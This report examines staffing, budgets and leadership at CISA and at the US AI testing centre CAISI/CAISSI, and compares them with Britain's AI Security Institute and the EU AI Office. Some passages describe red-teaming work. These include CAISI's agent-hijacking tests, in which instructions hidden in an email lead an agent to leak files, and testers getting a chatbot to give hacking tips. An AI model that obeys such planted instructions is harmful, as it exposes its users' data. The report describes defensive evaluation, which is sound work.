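In August five House Democrats asked GAO to review all of CISA. In a letter published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), they asked how the agency's workforce had changed over five years, how its programmes had changed as a result, and whether it uses staffing data to match people to its priorities. The last question is the most useful for the hiring drive. GAO's chemical study covers only one sector, and nobody outside CISA can yet tell whether the 329 planned jobs match the skills the agency lost.

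### The case for a smaller agency

The administration says it is returning CISA to its core work, which it defines as defending federal networks and coordinating with critical infrastructure operators. ITPro reports that the 2027 request would also consolidate "redundant security advisors and programs". The White House also accuses CISA of being part of a "Censorship Industrial Complex" because of its past work on misinformation.

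Some people outside the administration agree that CISA had grown in a disorganized way. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity official under Obama, told CyberScoop that he had seen overlap between policy and operational staff. Kate DiEmidio, formerly CISA's director of legislative affairs, said it needed to refocus after several years of rapid growth. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, thought CISA probably never needed to get involved in misinformation. But he said it had needed surgery "with a scalpel, not a sledgehammer".

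CISA's work on misinformation justifies little of the reduction, because the agency had largely stopped that work before Trump returned to office. Critics suspect another motive. In 2020 Trump fired CISA's first director, Christopher Krebs, who had publicly rejected claims that the presidential election was stolen. CyberScoop's sources trace the agency's low standing in the administration to that dispute.

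Andersen makes a narrower argument. In September he said CISA was concentrating on "the right people in the right roles right now" and had no headcount target. He gave priority to four divisions (operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications) and to regional field workers. Hiring 300 people for specific jobs is a sensible way to rebuild, and better than trying to restore every old post. The argument is weaker as a defence of the cuts, because CISA did not choose most of the people who left. The chemical staff in infrastructure security, one of Andersen's priorities, fell from 71 to 28.

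LoSapio took a similar position at his confirmation hearing on 19 November. When Slotkin asked whether he would recommend increasing or decreasing CISA's budget, he declined to choose until he had assessed the agency from inside. He promised to return with an analysis of the gaps and to ask for money if it was needed. "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security," he said, arguing that spending on the right solutions reduces risk.

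That is a reasonable answer from someone who has not yet seen the agency's internal data, but it leaves senators to decide on a budget without that data. LoSapio also avoided committing to the programme behind the water briefings. Slotkin weakened her own argument by citing recent disruptions at Microsoft, banks and the Federal Aviation Administration as signs of the danger, because the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack.

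### Scholars without jobs

CyberCorps, the scholarship programme that the Tech Force now draws on, already supplies the government with young cybersecurity specialists. It began in 2000 and pays tuition and a living stipend. Graduates must work in government for at least as long as they held the scholarship, and if they do not find a qualifying job within 18 months, the grant becomes a loan, often of more than $100,000. The National Science Foundation runs the programme with OPM, and between 4,000 and 5,000 people have taken part, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*.

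The scheme works only if agencies are hiring. In 2025 the freeze left many scholars legally required to take jobs that were not available. Agencies withdrew offers, and the programme cancelled the annual January job fair in Washington, where hundreds of scholars usually meet dozens of agencies, as described in Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). In July an official email advised scholars to "get creative" in their search. Some of the agencies at a September fair had no openings, and one student waited for hours in an online queue only to be told the same. A replacement for the January fair, promised for October, never took place.

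Kupor said that OPM was committed to the CyberCorps programme and would encourage agencies to use it. OPM also planned a "mass deferment" of the deadlines for finding jobs, according to CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*. A deferment protects graduates from sudden debt but does not give them work. The administration had meanwhile proposed cutting the programme's funding by 65%.

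CISA advertised 2026 internships for CyberCorps scholars, starting in May, but cancelled them because of the DHS funding lapse, CyberMaterial reports. Some applicants therefore lost a placement for the second year running. Agencies process interns' security clearances before they graduate, so the internships are useful beyond the summer. The cancellation came in the same spring as the plan to hire more than 300 people, and by September about 250 of CISA's recruits were waiting for clearances.

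The 549 CyberCorps candidates on OPM's June lists outnumbered the 329 people CISA planned to hire, and the Pentagon closed applications for a cyber apprenticeship early after receiving more than 15,000 (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). The shortage is therefore of experienced staff. CISA lost people who knew how a ransomware group operates or which manager to call at a chemical plant, and new graduates need years, and experienced colleagues to learn from, before they can replace them.

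In July the National Science Foundation extended the scholarships to AI and made the first awards to 14 universities, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*. The new scholars take on the same service obligation. Unless agencies reserve entry-level posts for them, the expansion will add to the number of graduates already waiting for jobs.

Restoring trust may take longer than restoring the posts. One scholar told CyberScoop that the government seemed to want "to fire me more than they want to hire me". Nick Leiserson, who worked for a congressman who championed the programme, said he did not know how the government could regain students' trust. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia expects the same difficulty with former CISA employees, after officials publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out.

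### More flaws to fix, and less time

AI has increased CISA's workload while the agency's staff has shrunk. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Finding these flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them before attackers discover them. "We're just not going to be able to keep up using traditional mechanisms," Andersen said in May, according to Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026). He was especially worried about open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers.

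When a new flaw is published, CISA's analysts judge how dangerous it is and whether attackers are already using it. Every federal agency then has to find the affected machines, test and install the fix, and check whether an intruder got in first. The White House now requires agencies to fix certain particularly dangerous flaws within three days. Agencies that used to do this work over a few weeks need staff available to do it immediately, and the 2025 departures left them with fewer such staff.

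A modest rise in flaws can overwhelm a team. Suppose ten analysts can assess 200 flaws a week, or 20 each. If 180 arrive each week, they keep up. If 250 arrive, the backlog grows by 50 a week. The manager can hire three more analysts, give the ten better tools so that each handles 25, or set aside the least dangerous fifth of the flaws.

CISA is trying all of these, but it has moved fastest on setting flaws aside. In June it prepared a binding order telling agencies to rank flaws by risk, whereas the earlier advice was to install every patch as quickly as possible. In September, the day before Andersen spoke to reporters, The Record reported that Microsoft's monthly release of fixes covered nearly 1,000 bugs and that CISA was warning of two that attackers were already exploiting. An agency that fixed those two first would remove the most urgent danger with a tiny share of the work.

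Ranking flaws depends on judgment, however, and mistakes do more harm as the list grows. Gene Moody of Action1, a company that sells patching software, told ITPro that when analysts are overloaded, important flaws compete for attention with a mass of low-value information. His firm profits from concern about patching, but an analyst who has half the time for each flaw is more likely to rank a dangerous one too low.

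AI tools may reduce the number of people needed for this part of the job. In July the administration launched a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate the search for flaws in critical infrastructure and give more companies access to advanced models, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Software can scan code and suggest repairs at a scale no team could match. It is less useful to the kind of small utility that regional staff used to help, one that has never dealt with CISA and does not know that a warning applies to its pumps.

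The president's June order on AI security gave CISA more duties, including a classified system for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to need government scrutiny. Andersen said the order would change the "minimum skill sets" the agency needs, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*. Even if CISA rehired everyone who left in 2025, it would still need people for work that barely existed when they were there.

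## The federal centre that tests advanced AI models

The June order also affected CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million to $15 million, depending on what one counts, and probably a few dozen staff. During 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing most of its test results and stopped recruiting, although the models it tests became more capable and the White House took more interest in such tests.

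### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the unit in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the unit, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

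In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused the unit on national security risks and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The unit became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 its name referred to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

Despite the centre's new name, its staff were still testing frontier models as they had under Biden, according to sources familiar with the centre cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in July 2026. But Lutnick also gave them other duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, these include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same small staff therefore judges American companies' models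 and defends those companies abroad, which could make them reluctant to publish a damaging result.

The AI Action Plan, a White House strategy from July 2025, added 17 tasks for the centre, such as developing voluntary standards and analysing international competition in AI. The Institute for Progress notes that the plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them. Congress has not written the centre's duties into law either, so a Commerce secretary can change them again.

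### How the testing works

Developers take part voluntarily. NIST (2026) described the terms of their agreements to its outside advisory committee in March. A developer gives the centre access to a model before and after release, and the centre shares its results with the developer in confidence. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break the model's safeguards.

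Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements with the centre in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Testers want these versions because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and attackers may find a way around the refusal.

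The centre leads a task force called TRAINS for dangers that take specialist knowledge to assess. Its members include the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The centre's own cyber team tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and another team covers chemistry and biology.

The centre also studies how easily an attacker can take over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. For example, an attacker might get an agent to leak files by hiding instructions in an email it reads. To test this, the staff built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic documents. They wrote a program that generates attacks and keeps improving them, to measure how much effort it takes to defeat each model. NIST told its committee that Chinese models were much more vulnerable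 than American ones. It also said that standard security tests often overrate a model's defences, because real attackers adapt.

The administration wants other countries to buy American AI, and the finding about Chinese models supports that aim, so outsiders have good reason to check it. The centre has given them some of what they need to do so. It published an early account of the hijacking experiments in January 2025 and released improved code for running them.

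The centre now regularly evaluates Chinese models. It has tested several from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and has examined whether they repeat Chinese Communist Party positions. It can test a model without an agreement when the developer releases the model's weights, the files needed to run it.

### The June order and its secret framework

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order sets up a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes:

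1. A small group of national security officials develops classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks the developers of those models for access for up to 30 days before the first release.
4. Developers release the model first to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

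The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives the government access for one week still complies. Developers can also decline altogether.

The White House finished the testing framework by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say whether a company had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His statement is an encouraging sign that companies will cooperate, but nobody outside the process can tell what the reviewers checked.

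The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra review would be hard to fit into a 30-day window, but the reviewer could assess the tests before any particular model arrives.

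CAISSI has a part in the framework, but its published mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The order gives the NSA the most important decision about a model's hacking ability. CAISSI's remaining strengths are its agreements with developers, its work on chemical and biological risks, and its experience testing many companies' models.

### The end of most public reports

In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported. The month before, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website on the new testing agreements without explanation. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press. In November the news agency found that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

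The halt was not complete, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The administration may be treating Chinese models differently from American ones, since the Action Plan specifically encouraged publishing results on Chinese models. If so, the public will learn about the weaknesses of foreign models but little about those of the models most Americans use.

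NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requested a $5 million increase for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. NIST promised to publish eight reports in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029 if Congress granted the increase, and four in 2027 if it did not.

Even four reports a year would have covered only a small part of the testing. The centre had always kept much of its work confidential, and developers would probably not hand over unreleased models otherwise. There is also good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But the centre could describe its methods and give a general verdict without revealing how to repeat an attack.

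The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards. Buyers can use the data to compare cars, and manufacturers can challenge a faulty test. Without published reports, outsiders cannot find errors in CAISSI's work, and CAISSI cannot easily defend itself against claims that it changed a result to please a company or the White House.

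### Reconciling the budget figures

News reports usually say the centre gets $10 million a year. Other accounts mention sums several times larger, but those are for AI work at NIST, not for the centre specifically.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation for the centre in fiscal year 2026 |
| About $15 million | That allocation plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan |
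| $27 million | The administration's request for the centre in fiscal year 2027 |
| $55 million to $56 million | All of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2026, including the centre |
| $73 million | The request for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2027, including the centre |

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, including up to $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter in which House members cited the same two figures and asked for more funding. The centre received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

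The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts it closer to one-sixth, probably because only Transformer counts the loan.

The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, ending on 30 September 2026. Unless Congress or the Commerce Department replaces it, the centre will have about a third less money in fiscal year 2027. The administration's request would more than make up for the loss by adding $16 million to a base that NIST puts at $11 million.

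Estimates of what the centre needs are much higher than its current budget. The Institute for Progress estimated that a basic version would cost $26 million a year and one that could carry out all its Action Plan tasks would cost $84 million. It based these figures on interviews with leading evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that an enlarged centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set it up with secure computing facilities. Both groups advocate a bigger centre, and their estimates depend heavily on how much work they want it to do.

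More money would not immediately lead to more testing. In fiscal year 2025, NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million it received for all its AI work, and it used the equivalent of 67 full-time staff although it had 81 posts. NIST does not break these figures down for the centre. The federal hiring freeze that year would have made it hard for NIST to recruit even with money available.

### How many people work there

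NIST's budget does not give a separate headcount for the centre. The nearest official figures cover all of NIST's AI work, for which the agency has 93 posts in fiscal year 2026 and expects to use the equivalent of 82 full-time staff. Most of the money for that work goes to other parts of NIST, so the centre's share of the staff is probably well below 82.

The budget figures allow a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee, including overheads, at about $350,000 a year. At that price, a centre that spent all of its $15 million on staff could employ about 43 people:

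$15 million ÷ $350,000 = 43

But the centre also has to pay for computing and outside contracts. The requested $16 million would add 34 posts, which NIST counts as 25 full-time staff in the first year because some recruits would start late. That comes to about $640,000 for each full-time employee, of which pay and benefits make up roughly a third. Applying that cost to the centre's $11 million base gives a much lower figure:

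$11 million ÷ $640,000 = 17

The centre therefore probably has between 17 and 43 paid staff, not counting guest researchers and people on loan from other agencies. The Associated Press reports that some staff have left, so the number may have been nearer the top of that range in early 2026 than in the autumn. Even 43 is a small number for six teams.

If Congress approved the increase, the centre's staff could roughly double. The 34 new posts include five scientists who specialise in evaluating AI, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. Each subject would still have few experts. If one of the hacking specialists resigned, for example, the centre would lose half of its new capacity in that field.

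### Recruiting evaluators

In early 2026, the centre openly recruited AI experts through NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, which invited them to work with it as federal employees, as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations. The invitation was still open in March, according to Smith's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (2026). Later that month, NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

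Before the centre's latest name change, NIST advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" on the Frontier Assessment team, which tests models before release. It used direct-hire authority, citing a severe shortage of candidates, and so avoided the problem that delayed FedRAMP's hiring.

The notice also shows how federal rules can make it hard for an expert to apply:

- Reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé.
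- Applicants qualify by experience alone, so a doctorate in machine learning does not count.
- All applicants must show experience of "customer service" and three other general skills, because the post belongs to the government's standard IT occupation.
- The standard four essay questions are optional and unscored, but applicants must certify that they did not use AI to write the answers.

A good researcher can meet these conditions, but one used to applying with a list of publications might submit the wrong kind of application. Unlike the Tech Force, the centre must also give priority to laid-off federal employees who score at least 85 on its assessment. That could help it recover some of the expertise that agencies lost in 2025.

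NIST advertised the job in its two upper pay bands. The lower band, ZP-IV, requires a year of experience equivalent to GS-12, and the higher, ZP-V, a year equivalent to GS-14. For the 2027 posts, NIST budgeted an average salary of $143,913 in the lower band and $169,279 in the higher one, though it can offer an individual more. Tech Force fellows can earn more than either figure, so the government may pay a recent graduate who modernises a housing database more than a scientist who tests whether a model can help to make a weapon. The comparison shows that the centre's budget was not built to compete even with other federal programmes. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 and says that senior researchers would need more.

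The centre also offers little job security. Appointments can last up to four years. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Staff must be U.S. citizens, disclose their finances and generally work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office helps recruitment because researchers at the AI companies there can join without moving.

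By 30 September 2026 the centre had stopped recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams and marks each as not hiring. One of them, Applied Systems, still takes researchers through a National Academies fellowship that accepts applications twice a year. NIST gives no reason for the stop. Possible causes include the end of the loan on the same day and the lack of a permanent director.

### Two directors in four months

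In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, but he lost the post within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days after he started.

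MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, wrote that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. If officials feared a conflict of interest, they could have required him to sell any shares. A general objection to industry experience seems unlikely, because Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, was the centre's head of AI safety in July.

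The case matters for recruitment because few people learn to evaluate frontier models outside the companies that build them. A researcher thinking of leaving one of these companies for the centre now has to consider that the White House might object to where they worked, and that they may already have given up stock by then.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. He left in July after three months, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head. Arvind Raman, who became NIST's director on 30 June, is the centre's acting director, but he also has to run NIST, which has the equivalent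 of about 2,500 full-time staff.

### Moving towards the White House

The centre formally reports to NIST's director, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, have been involved for months. On 12 October, CNA carried a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

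A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Events in the spring and summer support that argument. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Fall was briefed on what they could do, and his staff appear to have tested one of them days before it went offline. Transformer found that their work had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a contest between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Test results can improve a decision only if they reach the people making it, and Kratsios and Cairncross are better placed to deliver them than a director of NIST.

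The centre's closeness to the science adviser might also bring it money, since an adviser who is partly responsible for the centre has a stronger reason to argue for its budget than one who only observes it. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said evaluation experts are especially hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty".

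Critics worry that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and discretion. He thinks this neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Independence also matters more when findings are unwelcome. Evidence that an American model is dangerous could embarrass an administration that has promised to keep the United States ahead, and the officials who receive it first now work for the president.

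Scientists may be harder to recruit for the same reason. Many researchers accept lower pay for the chance to publish and to influence policy with their results. A centre close to the White House offers them more influence but, after June, less opportunity to publish, and Burns's removal suggests that political considerations can end an appointment. Kratsios's tours of duty depend on people who want to return to industry or a university, where published work helps them but classified work may not.

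So far, the drawbacks are easier to see than the benefits. Since Lutnick brought in the two officials, the centre has lost Fall, most of its public reports and its open vacancies, and its budget has not grown. Some of this may have other causes, and the transfer of the three officials is too recent to judge. A permanent director with a larger budget and permission to publish would be the best early sign that the supporters are right.

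Support for a larger budget is unusually broad. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing, and Mahmood, of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, says it lacks proper funding and legal authority. OpenAI would itself benefit, since a well-staffed centre can finish tests quickly and a favourable government result would reassure customers. That does not make its request wrong, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would gain more from a weak centre.

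In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to make the centre permanent (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs nearer $100 million and offered an amendment to that effect. According to FedScoop, he withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. Transformer's sources said he did so because House rules kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling.

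The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that, with $20 million, the centre could do roughly what it does now, but slightly better. Legal status might help more than the money, because a future secretary could not abolish the centre without Congress and applicants could expect it to outlast the administration. But a law that only confirmed the centre's existence would not stop officials from withholding its reports or replacing its director. Congress would have to add protections against both to the bill. Like the bill on Tech Force alumni, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

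## How Britain and the European Union staff their AI oversight bodies

CAISSI is short of money, has no permanent director and has stopped recruiting. Some of these difficulties may be inherent in the work, since every government that tests AI models competes with AI companies for the same people. Its closest counterparts are Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. The British institute, like CAISSI, tests models by agreement with their developers, while the AI Office enforces a law.

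### The size and budget of Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast AI was advancing. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that developers do not tell its researchers how they train their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it has to be careful as calls for regulation grow.

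Published figures for the size of the AI Security Institute conflict. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but the institute says it has "100+" technical staff alone. The most recent other total is from August 2025, when the institute had around 250 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. About 90 of them were technical, and many of the others worked on policy, operations and strategy. The institute's "100+" figure implies that the technical team has grown by at least a tenth since then.

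The institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026. That is about $88 million, or nearly nine times CAISSI's allocation. The Associated Press estimate is eight times.

Britain also funds the institute several years ahead. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for more than three and a half years at the current rate of spending. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, confirms that the Budget included the money. The Treasury did not say how many years the new money would cover, but it equals nearly two years of current spending.

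### Pay and recruitment in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute pays specialists more than their civil service grade would allow by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. In August 2026 it advertised a job managing its research on cyberattacks and autonomous AI (*Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, 2026). Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and at the top of that range, a base salary of £74,605 comes with an allowance of £70,395. The job is outside the pay framework that covers the government's other digital and data posts. The institute contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension but nothing on the allowance, so it can nearly double someone's pay without raising its pension costs.

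The maximum salary, about $195,000, is slightly below both the $197,200 cap on ordinary U.S. federal salaries and the top of the Tech Force range, and far below what AI companies pay. The New York Times reports that many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join.

The institute relies on benefits other than pay to attract these recruits. It offers early access to several unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and the chance to publish and to work with well-known researchers. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had led a team at OpenAI. Others came from universities and from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

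Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining and kept his post, whereas the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, from CAISSI.

Applicants submit a CV and a note of up to 500 words. Those who pass a screening interview do a take-home exercise based on the job, discuss it with someone already doing that job, and then have two more interviews. The process takes time, but it gives the institute a sample of each candidate's work before it decides. Hogarth told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy.

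For many technical roles the institute can hire people of nearly any nationality, while CAISSI can hire only U.S. citizens. But security vetting narrows the pool. The programme manager, for example, needs a clearance that normally requires five years' residence in the UK, so the open policy probably helps most in hiring foreigners who already live there.

There is little public evidence on how many people leave. According to Transformer, at least two members of the European AI Office moved to the institute in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from the institute to the Office. Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director in May 2026, but by the end of November the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung, then chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to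 the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### What the British institute publishes

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but held it back from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

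The institute also publishes a report on trends in frontier AI and research on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best models at hacking. Another of its studies found that chatbots can change people's political opinions. But it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Davies's team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours of attacks. As it does with other flaws, the institute passed the results to OpenAI so the company could fix the problem.

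CAISI worked much the same way until June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing most of its assessments. Protecting access to unreleased models is one possible reason for secrecy, but the British institute does not seem to have lost its access after publishing the Mythos findings. In August it was still offering recruits the chance to test several models before release.

### The European AI Office's staff

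The Commission planned in 2024 for the AI Office to have more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. In spring 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had reached that number, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In August a Commission official put the total at around 145, according to the Swedish outlet Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

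By then, however, the hiring plan had grown. Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following August, it was still about 15 short of that total.

About half the staff work in the two units that enforce the rules. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports that these units have 71 people combined. One handles regulation and compliance. The other, the safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the safety unit had 36 people in late July, slightly fewer than Virkkunen's figure.

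AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the European Commission's AI Office was expanding by 38 people. These are probably the roughly 40 posts for 2027 listed in the Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The Commission can postpone or cancel them, depending on the EU's 2027 budget and the seven-year budget that follows.

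Even with all 40, the two units would have only about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units should have at least 200.

### Contracts, pay and nationality in Brussels

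The Commission is filling the new posts with contract agents, whose initial one-year contracts it can extend to a total of six years. The maximum is two years longer than at CAISSI, but the first contract is short for someone leaving a permanent job to move to Brussels. Engineers and lawyers must also complete a nine-month probation.

Pay depends on a grade, and the grade depends on experience. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) sets out how one EU body assigns the grades, and Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), from another, gives the monthly basic salaries. Putting the two together gives these starting salaries for graduate-level staff:

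| Experience | Grade | Basic pay per month, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 |

If the Commission applies the same thresholds, engineers with six and 16 years' experience would both start on about €60,400 a year. Allowances and low taxes add to that, but they have little to do with skill. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu estimated that a specialist with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner in 2024 would take home about €4,670 a month, or €6,170 with two children under six. Britain's allowance, in contrast, goes to people with scarce technical skills.

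Applicants must be EU citizens and know two official EU languages, one of them thoroughly, which excludes even excellent researchers who speak only English. In a July 2026 advertisement for a legal officer, the European Commission (2026) encouraged candidates from 14 countries underrepresented among its staff, though it reserved no posts for them. Transformer reported that pressure to balance nationalities had slowed hiring and reduced the choice of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. CAISI also hires only U.S. citizens, but it probably loses fewer candidates to this rule because the largest AI companies are American.

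Hiring is slow in Brussels as well. The Commission closed applications for the first technical posts on 27 March 2024 and expected to hold interviews from late spring to autumn, so some candidates could wait six months for an interview. For the 2027 posts, it took expressions of interest until 8 September 2026. Candidates must also register in a separate database and pass a multiple-choice test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited, as happens in Washington.

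Senior posts took longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the European Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).
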